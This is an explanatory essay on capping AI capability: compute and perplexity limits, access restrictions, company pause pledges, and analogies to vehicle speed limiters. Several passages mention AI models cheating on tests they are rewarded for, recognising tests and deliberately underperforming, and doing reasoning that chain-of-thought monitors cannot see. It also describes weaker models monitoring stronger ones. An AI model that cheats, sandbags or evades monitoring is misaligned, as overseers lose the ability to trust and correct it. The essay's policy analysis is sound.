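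Developers can also limit how much an agent does in a given time. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) imagine a company that raises the number of requests its customers can make per hour. Simple agents built on its model used to stall a few minutes into each hour. The higher limit makes them practical, and some people use them for cyberattacks and political manipulation. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except a few approved customers, such as emergency services. Like the cap on an insulin pump's basal rate, an hourly limit gives people time to notice a problem and respond. But it works only while the developer controls access, and *Deployment corrections* states that most such restrictions can't be enforced on open models.

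In 2024 most experts seem to have thought that limits of this kind were feasible. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists about 27 safety measures. One was "capability restrictions", defined as limits on risky abilities of deployed models, such as setting new sub-goals, carrying out long tasks, calling other software or browsing the web. No more than 9% of the experts called any given measure technically infeasible. Unlearning drew more doubt than almost any other measure, but only 8% called it infeasible.

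These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Experts counted against a measure only if they chose "not feasible", so those who didn't know counted in its favour. Participants also had to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator supervised it, so their answers leave out the commercial and political difficulties. Only 8% of the participants worked in industry.

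The experts were more cautious in their written comments. Several expected capability restrictions to reduce the risk of attacks on infrastructure and of biological or chemical weapons, but doubted that developers could isolate a single ability and thought economic incentives would work against the restrictions. Others expected skilled programmers to get around the restrictions. The doubt about isolating abilities looks justified after Kimi K3.1 Pro. The concern about incentives also looks justified, since companies now pay for AI agents that can browse, use tools and carry out long tasks, all of which the survey listed as risky abilities to restrict.

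### Artificial stupidity

Very few people have proposed making an AI less intelligent for safety, but the idea of deliberate imperfection is old. In 1950, Alan Turing described a machine that tries to pass as human. When asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100.

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the limits of human thought and recommended that designers give a general AI similar limits as a safety measure, for example by restricting its memory, computing power and speed. A machine that is no better than a person at a task should be easier for people to understand and stop, and less able to improve itself rapidly.

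Even if each machine were limited to human ability, a company could copy the software and run 10,000 machines at once, and together they might achieve far more than any person could supervise. Such a limit would also remove much of what customers want. People can hold only a handful of items in working memory, while Moonshot AI advertises that Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at a time, the length of several novels. No major developer has adopted human limits as a design rule.

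Parts of the idea survive in more modest forms. The incident plan by O'Brien, Ee and Williams includes temporarily reducing the amount of text a model can consider at once if the model turns out to be dangerous. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and their co-authors had a less capable model check the code that a stronger one wrote. They trusted the weaker model because they judged it incapable of elaborate deception, although its limited ability also meant that it would miss some of the stronger model's tricks. Proposals to limit the overall capability of the strongest models are more recent.

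### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic responded to a leap in hacking ability by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

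This restricted access to approved organisations but left the model as capable as it would have been for a criminal. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. These safeguards are an enforced cap because the stronger model keeps its abilities and the safeguards limit when customers can use them.

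| | Access restriction | Enforced cap | Intrinsic cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 | A model that never learned to write exploits |
| What it limits | Who may use the model | Which requests the stronger model answers | What the weights contain |
| If an approved user turns hostile | No protection | The weaker model answers, if the safeguards spot the request | The model lacks the skill |
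| If a thief copies the weights | No protection | No protection | The thief has to train the skill in |

If a developer passes flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, customers whose harmless requests are flagged by mistake still get an answer. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the safeguards catch 99% of those but also flag 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, they would flag 990 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Refusing them all would leave about ten harmless requests unanswered for every dangerous one stopped. Using a weaker model avoids this, which makes it easier for the developer to set the safeguards cautiously.

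The other ten dangerous requests would reach the stronger model, so the arrangement has the same weakness as refusals. It is easier to test, though, because the weaker model's ability is fixed, and Anthropic can measure in advance the most help that model could give in response to a diverted request.

Anthropic could use either method only because it had not released the weights. An intrinsic cap would also have protected against theft, but it would have taken the skill away from the organisations in Project Glasswing, which needed it to repair their software. The restrictions on access and requests gave those organisations only a little time for repairs, because by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI rated as comparable to Anthropic's best model of June.

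## Ceilings on general AI capability

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that removing one dangerous skill may barely change what a model can do, so some people propose limiting AI's overall capability. This requires a measure of general capability, or at least something that rises and falls with it. The two main candidates are the amount of computation that goes into a model and how well the model predicts text.

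### Limits on computation

The hard caps on computation that Aguirre proposes come with exact figures. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, gives them in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication):

- at most 10²⁷ FLOP in total, counting training, may go into anything a model produces
- at most 10²⁰ FLOP per second may go into running it

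By the chapter's rough estimate, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips run a model at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the speed cap allows around 100,000 of them. A cluster of that size would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, nobody had trained a model with that much computation.

The cap on the total is meant to keep models from becoming too powerful, and the speed cap to keep them from working too fast for people to follow. The speed cap covers a whole system of connected models, so a company could not escape it by linking thousands of copies, although it could presumably run them separately. The first cap is close to intrinsic because a model trained within it lacks the abilities that more training would have produced. A thief who copied the weights would get only the weaker model. The speed cap is an enforced cap, because the same weights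 would run faster on more chips.

Aguirre chose computation mostly because regulators can count and find it. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make. One company, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. Regulators would therefore need the cooperation of only a handful of firms to check compliance.

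The chips could also do some of the enforcement. Each could carry a secret cryptographic key, connect only to chips on an approved list, and stop after a licensed amount of work until a regulator renewed the licence. A regulator could also check a chip's location by timing its signed replies. Light covers about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question can be no more than 1,500 km from where the question was sent.

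The weakness is that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as Aguirre acknowledges. Better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. The chapter cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, after three years 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what originally took 1.6 × 10²⁸, and a regulator would have to cut the cap to a tenth every two and a half years to keep capability constant. Each cut would also bring smaller and more ordinary computers under the rules.

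Better data have a similar effect, and a limit on chips does not stop anyone from collecting better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improved data made training 12 times as efficient, and improved models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years. These figures may not hold for the strongest models, because the largest training runs in the study used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of Aguirre's cap.

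Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP already looks too high to restrain much. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. They included models that had advanced the state of the art. The comparison is rough, because Aguirre wants to count more than a single training run, but his cap would probably have stopped none of them. He calls the figure a starting point, to be adjusted as people learn how capability grows with computation.

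### Perplexity

A regulator could avoid the problem of improving algorithms by measuring what training achieves instead of what goes into it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a way to do this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). The post also included the company's own measurements, which competitors would not normally see.

Large models go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and mathematics and receives rewards for good results. Perplexity describes the model after the first stage. For each token in a test text, researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and calculate the loss, −ln *p*. A token that the model thought 90% likely adds a loss of 0.11, and one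 it thought 1% likely adds 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(total loss / number of tokens)

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as of a coin toss. Researchers often quote the average loss, also called log-perplexity. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2 or lower.

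Predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and Pachocki believes that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to compress text well. He thinks other techniques mainly harness that intelligence, and that surprising new abilities appear mostly when compression improves. If he is right, a limit on how low a model's perplexity can go would hold back even the dangerous abilities nobody has thought to test for.

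He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Stanciuc points out that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Pachocki's closest figure is a forecast that models will gain further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of around 2), though he says he does not know what those abilities will be. Robot designers can work from pain thresholds, but nobody has comparable evidence about the loss at which a model becomes dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*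 that Pachocki lists the gap between loss and practical tests among the difficulties. Another difficulty is that nobody knows how much loss would remain even for a perfect predictor.

The milestone also needs a numerical threshold. The FDA told the makers of Sedasys that two rescues among 7,430 patients would keep the restriction in place. A similar rule for AI might state what share of planted misbehaviour a new monitor has to catch. Without a threshold, developers could declare the milestone reached whenever they wanted to move on.

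Perplexity is fairly directly connected to monitoring. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. This seems to be the best argument for Pachocki's choice, because the limit would restrain some of the thinking that current monitors cannot see. It would not restrain all of it, since changes to a model's architecture can also increase what the model does silently.

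### How soon a limit would start to matter

A limit somewhat below today's loss may leave little time to agree on the details. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old rate but about eight months at the new one. For comparison, the EU's AI Act took roughly three and a half years from proposal to law.

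The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then caught up all at once by using its two-year backlog of ordinary research and computing power. OpenAI's data fit this account. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If gw is right, the fall should slow once the backlog is used up.

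The measurements are also uncertain. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code as the test text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the line is partly an artefact of recent models' extra training on code. A study of open-weight models by Vladimir Ivanov, discussed below, makes this explanation less likely because it found similar results for code and ordinary web text. Even at half the rate, there would be little more than a year to agree on a limit at 0.70.

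### Tokens of different sizes

On the day the proposal appeared, David Manheim objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that developers split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity without improving their predictions.

Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). One splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 300.

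| | Model with 200 tokens | Model with 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 200 nats | 200 nats |
| Average loss per token | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 2.72 | 1.95 |
| Loss per character, if the passage has 1,000 characters | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If both models were capped at a perplexity of 2, the second would already be past the limit. The first could keep improving until its total loss fell 31%, to 139 nats. Developers would have a reason to use fewer, longer tokens, and those who already did so would have the most room to improve.

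Measuring loss per character fixes this, as the last row shows. The number of characters does not depend on how a model splits the text, so both models have the same loss per character. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied to Manheim that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. He accepts that the wording leaves room for the adjustment, but thinks rivals should not have to argue for a fair rule.

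Developers would also need to measure loss on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the two companies' loss curves fall but not the loss levels, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he gave three reasons why loss is a poor basis for a limit.

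The first is that loss does not register anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan set the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Measuring loss per character does not solve this problem, because loss is still measured before reinforcement learning begins.

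In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, corrected their perplexities for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) did not depend on better perplexity.

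Developers who kept to a fixed perplexity would gain about 14 points over two years instead of 27. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a limit could achieve, and only if closed models behave like open ones. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else. Still, Ivanov points out that halving the pace is better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount.

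凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan also worries a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give a model aims its makers did not intend. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments and says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

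This creates a tradeoff between two dangers. Lower perplexity lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning, while more reinforcement learning gives it more chances to learn unwanted behavior. It isn't obvious which is worse. Models such as o3 do much of their work in written reasoning, which a monitor can at least read, so Pachocki's limit might still be worth having if a second limit covered reinforcement learning. He mentioned "other measurements", but the post doesn't specify them.

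### A measure that developers would want to fail

Kaplan's remaining reason is that measured loss is easy to manipulate. Companies usually want their models to look good on a test, but under a ceiling they would want them to look worse. They could raise a model's measured loss without making it weaker by changing how they train it or format the test.

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite, but it could be extremely capable in every other way. Inspectors would notice that trick, but they might not notice if a developer kept anything resembling the test text out of pretraining and taught it to the model later.

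Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thinks perplexity is otherwise harder to distort than most measures. Larsen and colleagues prefer perplexity to a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. An agreement could also reduce distortion by having an outside body choose the test text and keep it secret.

Another objection is that even completely honest developers can keep looking for better ways to train models while the limit holds, then use them all when it rises. If their methods became 2.5 times as efficient each year, they would be about six times as efficient after two years, and lifting the limit would lead to a sudden jump in capability. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, would rather cap computation or delay the use of new models, and argues that any scheme needs to slow research as well as training. Larsen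 and colleagues think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing progress, and could be one part of a larger scheme.

### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, between Pachocki's post and Kaplan's reply, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

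According to a commentary by Downes (2026), the two principles of *People must remain in control of the future* are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

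The proposal does not specify a numerical limit or who would enforce it. It mentions perplexity as a possible measure, but perplexity compares models with one another, not with people. Researchers could put people on the same scale by asking them to guess a text token by token, but the scores would be little help in judging whether those people could supervise a machine. Current AI is also far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so any single figure for the gap between them would depend on which tasks it included.

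The wording also allows the ceiling to rise. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits can increase as confidence in safety measures grows and "as human capabilities grow". If human capabilities include what people can do with the help of AI, each better model would raise its own limit. Moonshot's cap on hacking had a similar flaw because it depended on what competitors had released.

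The second principle is more useful because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the FDA does with medical devices, and could work with almost any measure. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as sufficient. Altman has suggested that discussion of perplexity could build on a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards, but agreeing to write standards does not set a limit that an inspector could check.

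### Measuring the finished model, and waiting

Kaplan's main concern is recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. He would keep pretraining loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure the risks more directly than loss does. For example, a test of whether a model can deceive its monitor bears directly on whether people can supervise it. But a developer can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, whereas a test of the finished model can only show that it exceeds a cap once it has been built. These tests can also be manipulated, as loss can, since a company can test its model half-heartedly and a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. It would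 make sense to use loss to decide whether to train a model and capability tests to decide what to do with it afterwards.

A cap on general capability would have to cover unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three such models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the latest scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released. A company can use a model like that in its own research for months, so a rule that applied only at release would miss the main route to self-improvement.

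For this stage, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, a rule that doesn't require measuring capability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the rule and called for a "speed limit" on the same day as Altman and Brockman's post. He also said the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

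A waiting period slows progress without setting a ceiling. Fourteen days is short but not trivial when new internal models arrive every month or two, and people could use the time to test a model before it influences its successors. An auditor with access to the company's records could also check the dates to verify that the company waited, but nobody can yet verify a limit on intelligence.

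## Why caps are loosened or kept

A cap holds if the machine still cannot exceed the limit in ordinary use after somebody has had a reason to want more. Once that pressure arrives, there are four possible outcomes:

- Kept. The limit stays where it was, and machines in use still respect it.
- Raised after new evidence. The body in charge learns something about safety that justifies a higher limit.
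- Raised without new evidence. The limit moves because of cost, demand or competition.
- Withdrawn. Nothing replaces the limit, or only a warning does.

Evidence here means evidence about harm, such as data showing that the stronger version is safe enough or that the limit never prevented an accident. A cap's expense, or its absence among rivals, may be a good reason to change it, but neither is evidence about whether the change is safe. A cap doesn't count as kept if it remains in the rules but the machines exceed it.

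### Why safety margins shrink

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) is an influential account of how organisations lose their safety margins. In his model, people can do a job in many acceptable ways within three limits: the organisation must not lose too much money, the workload must be bearable, and the work must be safe. Managers push the work away from the financial limit and staff push it away from the workload limit, so both push it towards the safety limit.

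The movement comes from small variations in daily work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Somebody skips a check or tries a quicker method, and the change tends to stick if it saves money or effort. Backup protections can hide the danger, because weakening one of several defences has no visible effect and people have no sign that they are relying on the others.

One of his examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Separate departments had decided the ship's load, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure. Each decision saved something for the department that made it, but none of the decision-makers could see how little safety margin was left overall.

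A cap is especially vulnerable to this process if it costs money every day and prevents a rare harm. Suppose a speed cap costs a factory €1,000 a day in lost output and prevents an accident that would otherwise happen about once in 50 years and cost €30 million. The cap costs €365,000 a year and saves an average of €600,000 a year, so it is worth keeping. But a manager who removes it and stays for five years increases the factory's output by about €1.8 million, and has roughly a 90% chance of leaving before any accident happens.

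Rasmussen's model describes how people work, so applying it to caps such as speed limiters and dose limits is an extension. It predicts that such a cap will loosen gradually unless something constantly pushes back. Safety campaigns can do that, but Rasmussen thought they worked only while they continued. Wider margins don't solve the problem either, because people adapt and use them up. He recommends finding the real boundary of safe operation and making it visible, since working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably. On this view, a robot force limit based on pain measurements should last longer than a round number that nobody can explain.

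A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift Rasmussen described. That shows the forces in the model are enough to produce drift, though not that they explain any particular accident.

### Ceilings agreed among competitors

Car and motorcycle makers have several times agreed to limit what their products could do while customers were asking for more. These limits applied to human-driven machines and did not restrict autonomy, but they are useful evidence of how rivals behave under a shared cap.

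#### Japan's limits on power and speed

Japanese carmakers made two agreements, one limiting speed and the other engine power. The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008) traces the first to the mid-1970s, when police and government were worried about street gangs speeding in cars and on motorcycles. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers' Association suggested that its members fit a device that cut off fuel at 180 km/h. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman’s Agreement Explained* dates the limiter to 1989, along with the second agreement, which capped engine power at 280 metric horsepower (206 kW). Road deaths had passed 10,000 a year, and the industry feared a race to build ever more powerful cars.

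Carmakers appear to have followed the power limit mostly in their published figures. Nissan lists exactly 280 PS for its 1989 Skyline GT-R, but The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History* cites a motoring journalist's finding that the car produced about 320 horsepower, roughly 15% more. This is a weak source for a precise figure.

In July 2004 the chairman of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association announced the end of the power limit, and that October Honda (2004) introduced a 300-horsepower Legend. Years later, a member of a government working group asked why ordinary cars had far more power than public roads required. The association's reply, *WG委員への補足説明・意見*, gave three main reasons for lifting the limit. First, data from an accident research institute and from insurers had shown no correlation between maximum power and accidents. Second, more powerful engines could also be more efficient,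 so lifting the limit gave engineers more freedom to improve fuel economy. Third, the association cited international considerations without explaining them, although The News Wheel describes more powerful foreign cars as a growing problem for Japanese makers.

New evidence was the apparent reason for ending the cap, but the association's reply includes no figures, and data from cars built under a ceiling can't show much about cars far above it. The evidence also came from an industry with commercial reasons to want the change. Still, the finding is plausible. The power needed to overcome air resistance rises with roughly the cube of speed, so 15% more power raises a car's top speed by only about 5%. The limiter stopped Japanese cars at 180 km/h anyway, so in practice the power cap restrained acceleration.

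The association kept the speed limiter when it dropped the power limit. A ceiling of 180 km/h was little burden on Japanese carmakers at home, where the highest legal speed was about 100 km/h. It therefore still let drivers exceed the legal limit by about 80 km/h.

#### Motorcycles at 300 km/h

In 1999 Suzuki launched the Hayabusa, a motorcycle that reached between 303 and 312 km/h in magazine tests and beat the previous record by an unusually wide margin, and Kawasaki was preparing a rival. Japanese and European manufacturers feared that European governments would regulate the fastest motorcycles or ban their import, and they informally agreed to limit their machines electronically to about 300 km/h (186 mph). The limit took full effect with the 2001 models. No published text of the agreement seems to exist, and SlashGear's *The Unspoken Rule* qualifies its account with "at least that's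 how the story goes".

Owners could tamper with the limiter. MV Agusta, a small Italian motorcycle maker, later sold a model named after its claimed top speed of 312 km/h (194 mph). The large manufacturers mostly stayed within the limit. When Suzuki redesigned the Hayabusa for 2008, it raised the engine's power by 11 or 12% but left the top speed at 186 mph.

Three features probably helped motorcycle makers keep their shared cap on top speed. All the main rivals stopped at the same speed, so none had to concede the title of fastest motorcycle. Magazines routinely measured top speed, so they would soon have caught a maker who cheated, whereas engine power is harder for outsiders to check. Companies could also still compete on acceleration, which riders can use far more often than the last few kilometres per hour.

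#### Germany's 250 km/h

The German limit had a more openly political purpose. European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters* reports that BMW began it in 1987 by limiting its twelve-cylinder 750i to 250 km/h to defuse efforts to impose an autobahn speed limit. Mercedes, Audi and others followed, according to Just Auto, but Porsche did not. Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* traces the agreement to pressure from the Green Party in the 1970s. That date looks wrong, because the party was founded in 1980.

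Safety can only have been a small part of the reason for capping cars at 250 km/h. At that speed, a car has 3.7 times the kinetic energy it has at 130 km/h, the limit that campaigners have sought more recently. The cap would have affected few journeys, although the Los Angeles Times' *A Brake on Speed Demons* (1992) describes a racing driver who reached 250 km/h (155 mph) in a Mercedes on the way from Frankfurt to Bonn and was sometimes overtaken.

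The carmakers got the political result they wanted, though it isn't clear that their restraint produced it. The Los Angeles Times predicted in 1992 that Germany would get a general speed limit. Germany still had none when Fortune (2020) reported that slightly more than half of Germans supported a limit of 130 km/h. Carmakers opposed it, and Daimler, which owned Mercedes, said it preferred "not to restrict customers, but offer products they want".

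By then the manufacturers had loosened their own limit too. European Rubber Journal attributes the change to competition in a small market with high profit margins, where Audi, BMW and Lexus wanted to match the fastest models from Mercedes and Porsche. Manufacturers now sell the extra speed. The BMW M3 CS comes with the M Driver's Package as standard and is electronically limited to 174 mph (280 km/h). Autocar India's *The curious case of the 250kph speed limiter* reports that packages from Audi and Mercedes' AMG division raise the limit to 300 km/h or slightly more. Better tyres may have made these speeds less dangerous than they were in 1987, but the accounts of the change attribute it to rivalry.

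The German case fits Rasmussen's model best. The limit reduced sales, its safety benefit was invisible, and one important competitor had never joined. In Japan, cars gradually exceeded the limit while their published figures stayed within it. The motorcycle limit is a partial exception, which suggests that a shared limit can last if breaches are easy to see and companies have something else to compete on.

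### AI companies' promises to pause

Several AI developers have adopted conditional caps, promising not to train or release a model beyond a stated level of ability until they have specified safeguards ready. In 2023, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. OpenAI published a framework with similar thresholds that December.

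The companies have since weakened these promises, mostly by making them depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in February 2025, recommends some measures to the whole industry and says that whether the company adopts them itself may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It explains that such measures benefit society much less if only some developers apply them.

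OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to loosen its requirements quietly, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

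A company can also loosen a threshold by redefining the safeguard. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. About a week later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard.

The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what others did. Anthropic separated the measures it would take by itself from those it recommended for the industry as a whole, and promised regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap. It kept a narrower undertaking to delay development if it was leading the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The company gave several reasons:

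- Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.
- Governments had not followed with regulation, and the political climate had turned against it.
- One company could probably not meet some of the higher requirements alone, such as security against the most capable state-backed hackers.

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This argument has some merit, since the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's June 2026 model within about five months, and a pause at Anthropic alone would not have kept that ability from spreading for long. The point about unclear tests is a less persuasive reason to loosen a cap. When the FDA could not tell whether Sedasys was safe without trained staff on site, it required those staff and left it to the company to prove they were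 unnecessary, which the company never did.

None of these reasons is evidence that more capable models had become safer. By the definitions above, Anthropic therefore withdrew its pledge without new evidence, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserved the right to do something similar. Companies may still choose to wait. After dropping the pledge, Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks in late 2026. But outsiders can't rely on such delays, because the company is free to shorten them.

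In 2024, Uuk and colleagues surveyed experts about red lines that a third party sets and that trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment. Between 51% and 78% agreed that these would effectively reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. The survey did not cover the competitive problem that the companies cite.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

A company that would lose too much by pausing alone could agree with its competitors to pause together, as the motorcycle makers did, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to withhold a better product can do that.

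On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. The claim looks difficult to prove from public statements alone, because companies that independently reach the same view have not made an agreement, and US courts generally protect joint efforts to persuade the government to regulate. A private deal to stop at a certain perplexity would be much more open to legal challenge.

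A good motive would not necessarily make such a deal legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Regulators also have reason to be suspicious of agreements to hold technology back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement.

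Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but this guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. A waiver passed by Congress could prevent such lawsuits, but it might also protect agreements that mainly serve the companies' profits or keep out smaller rivals. A cap set by law would largely avoid the problem, since companies that each obey a rule don't need to agree with one another. However, Rasmussen reports that US regulators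 typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules, which is longer than most AI companies have been selling chatbots.

### The main caps compared

The table below covers caps with good records, which often exist because of an accident, a dispute or a commercial failure. A limit that worked without incident in a factory for 30 years would probably not appear, so the outcomes in the table are weak evidence of how often caps are kept in general.

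Companies that could lift a limit on their own, as DJI and Boeing could, often did so once the limit became inconvenient. Limits controlled by an outside body usually changed more slowly, although the UN more than doubled its speed limit for automated driving within two years. Several of the caps that lasted left users another way to get the performance they wanted. Factories could run robots faster when nobody was close, and OpenAPS users who wanted quicker control got small boluses instead of a higher basal rate.

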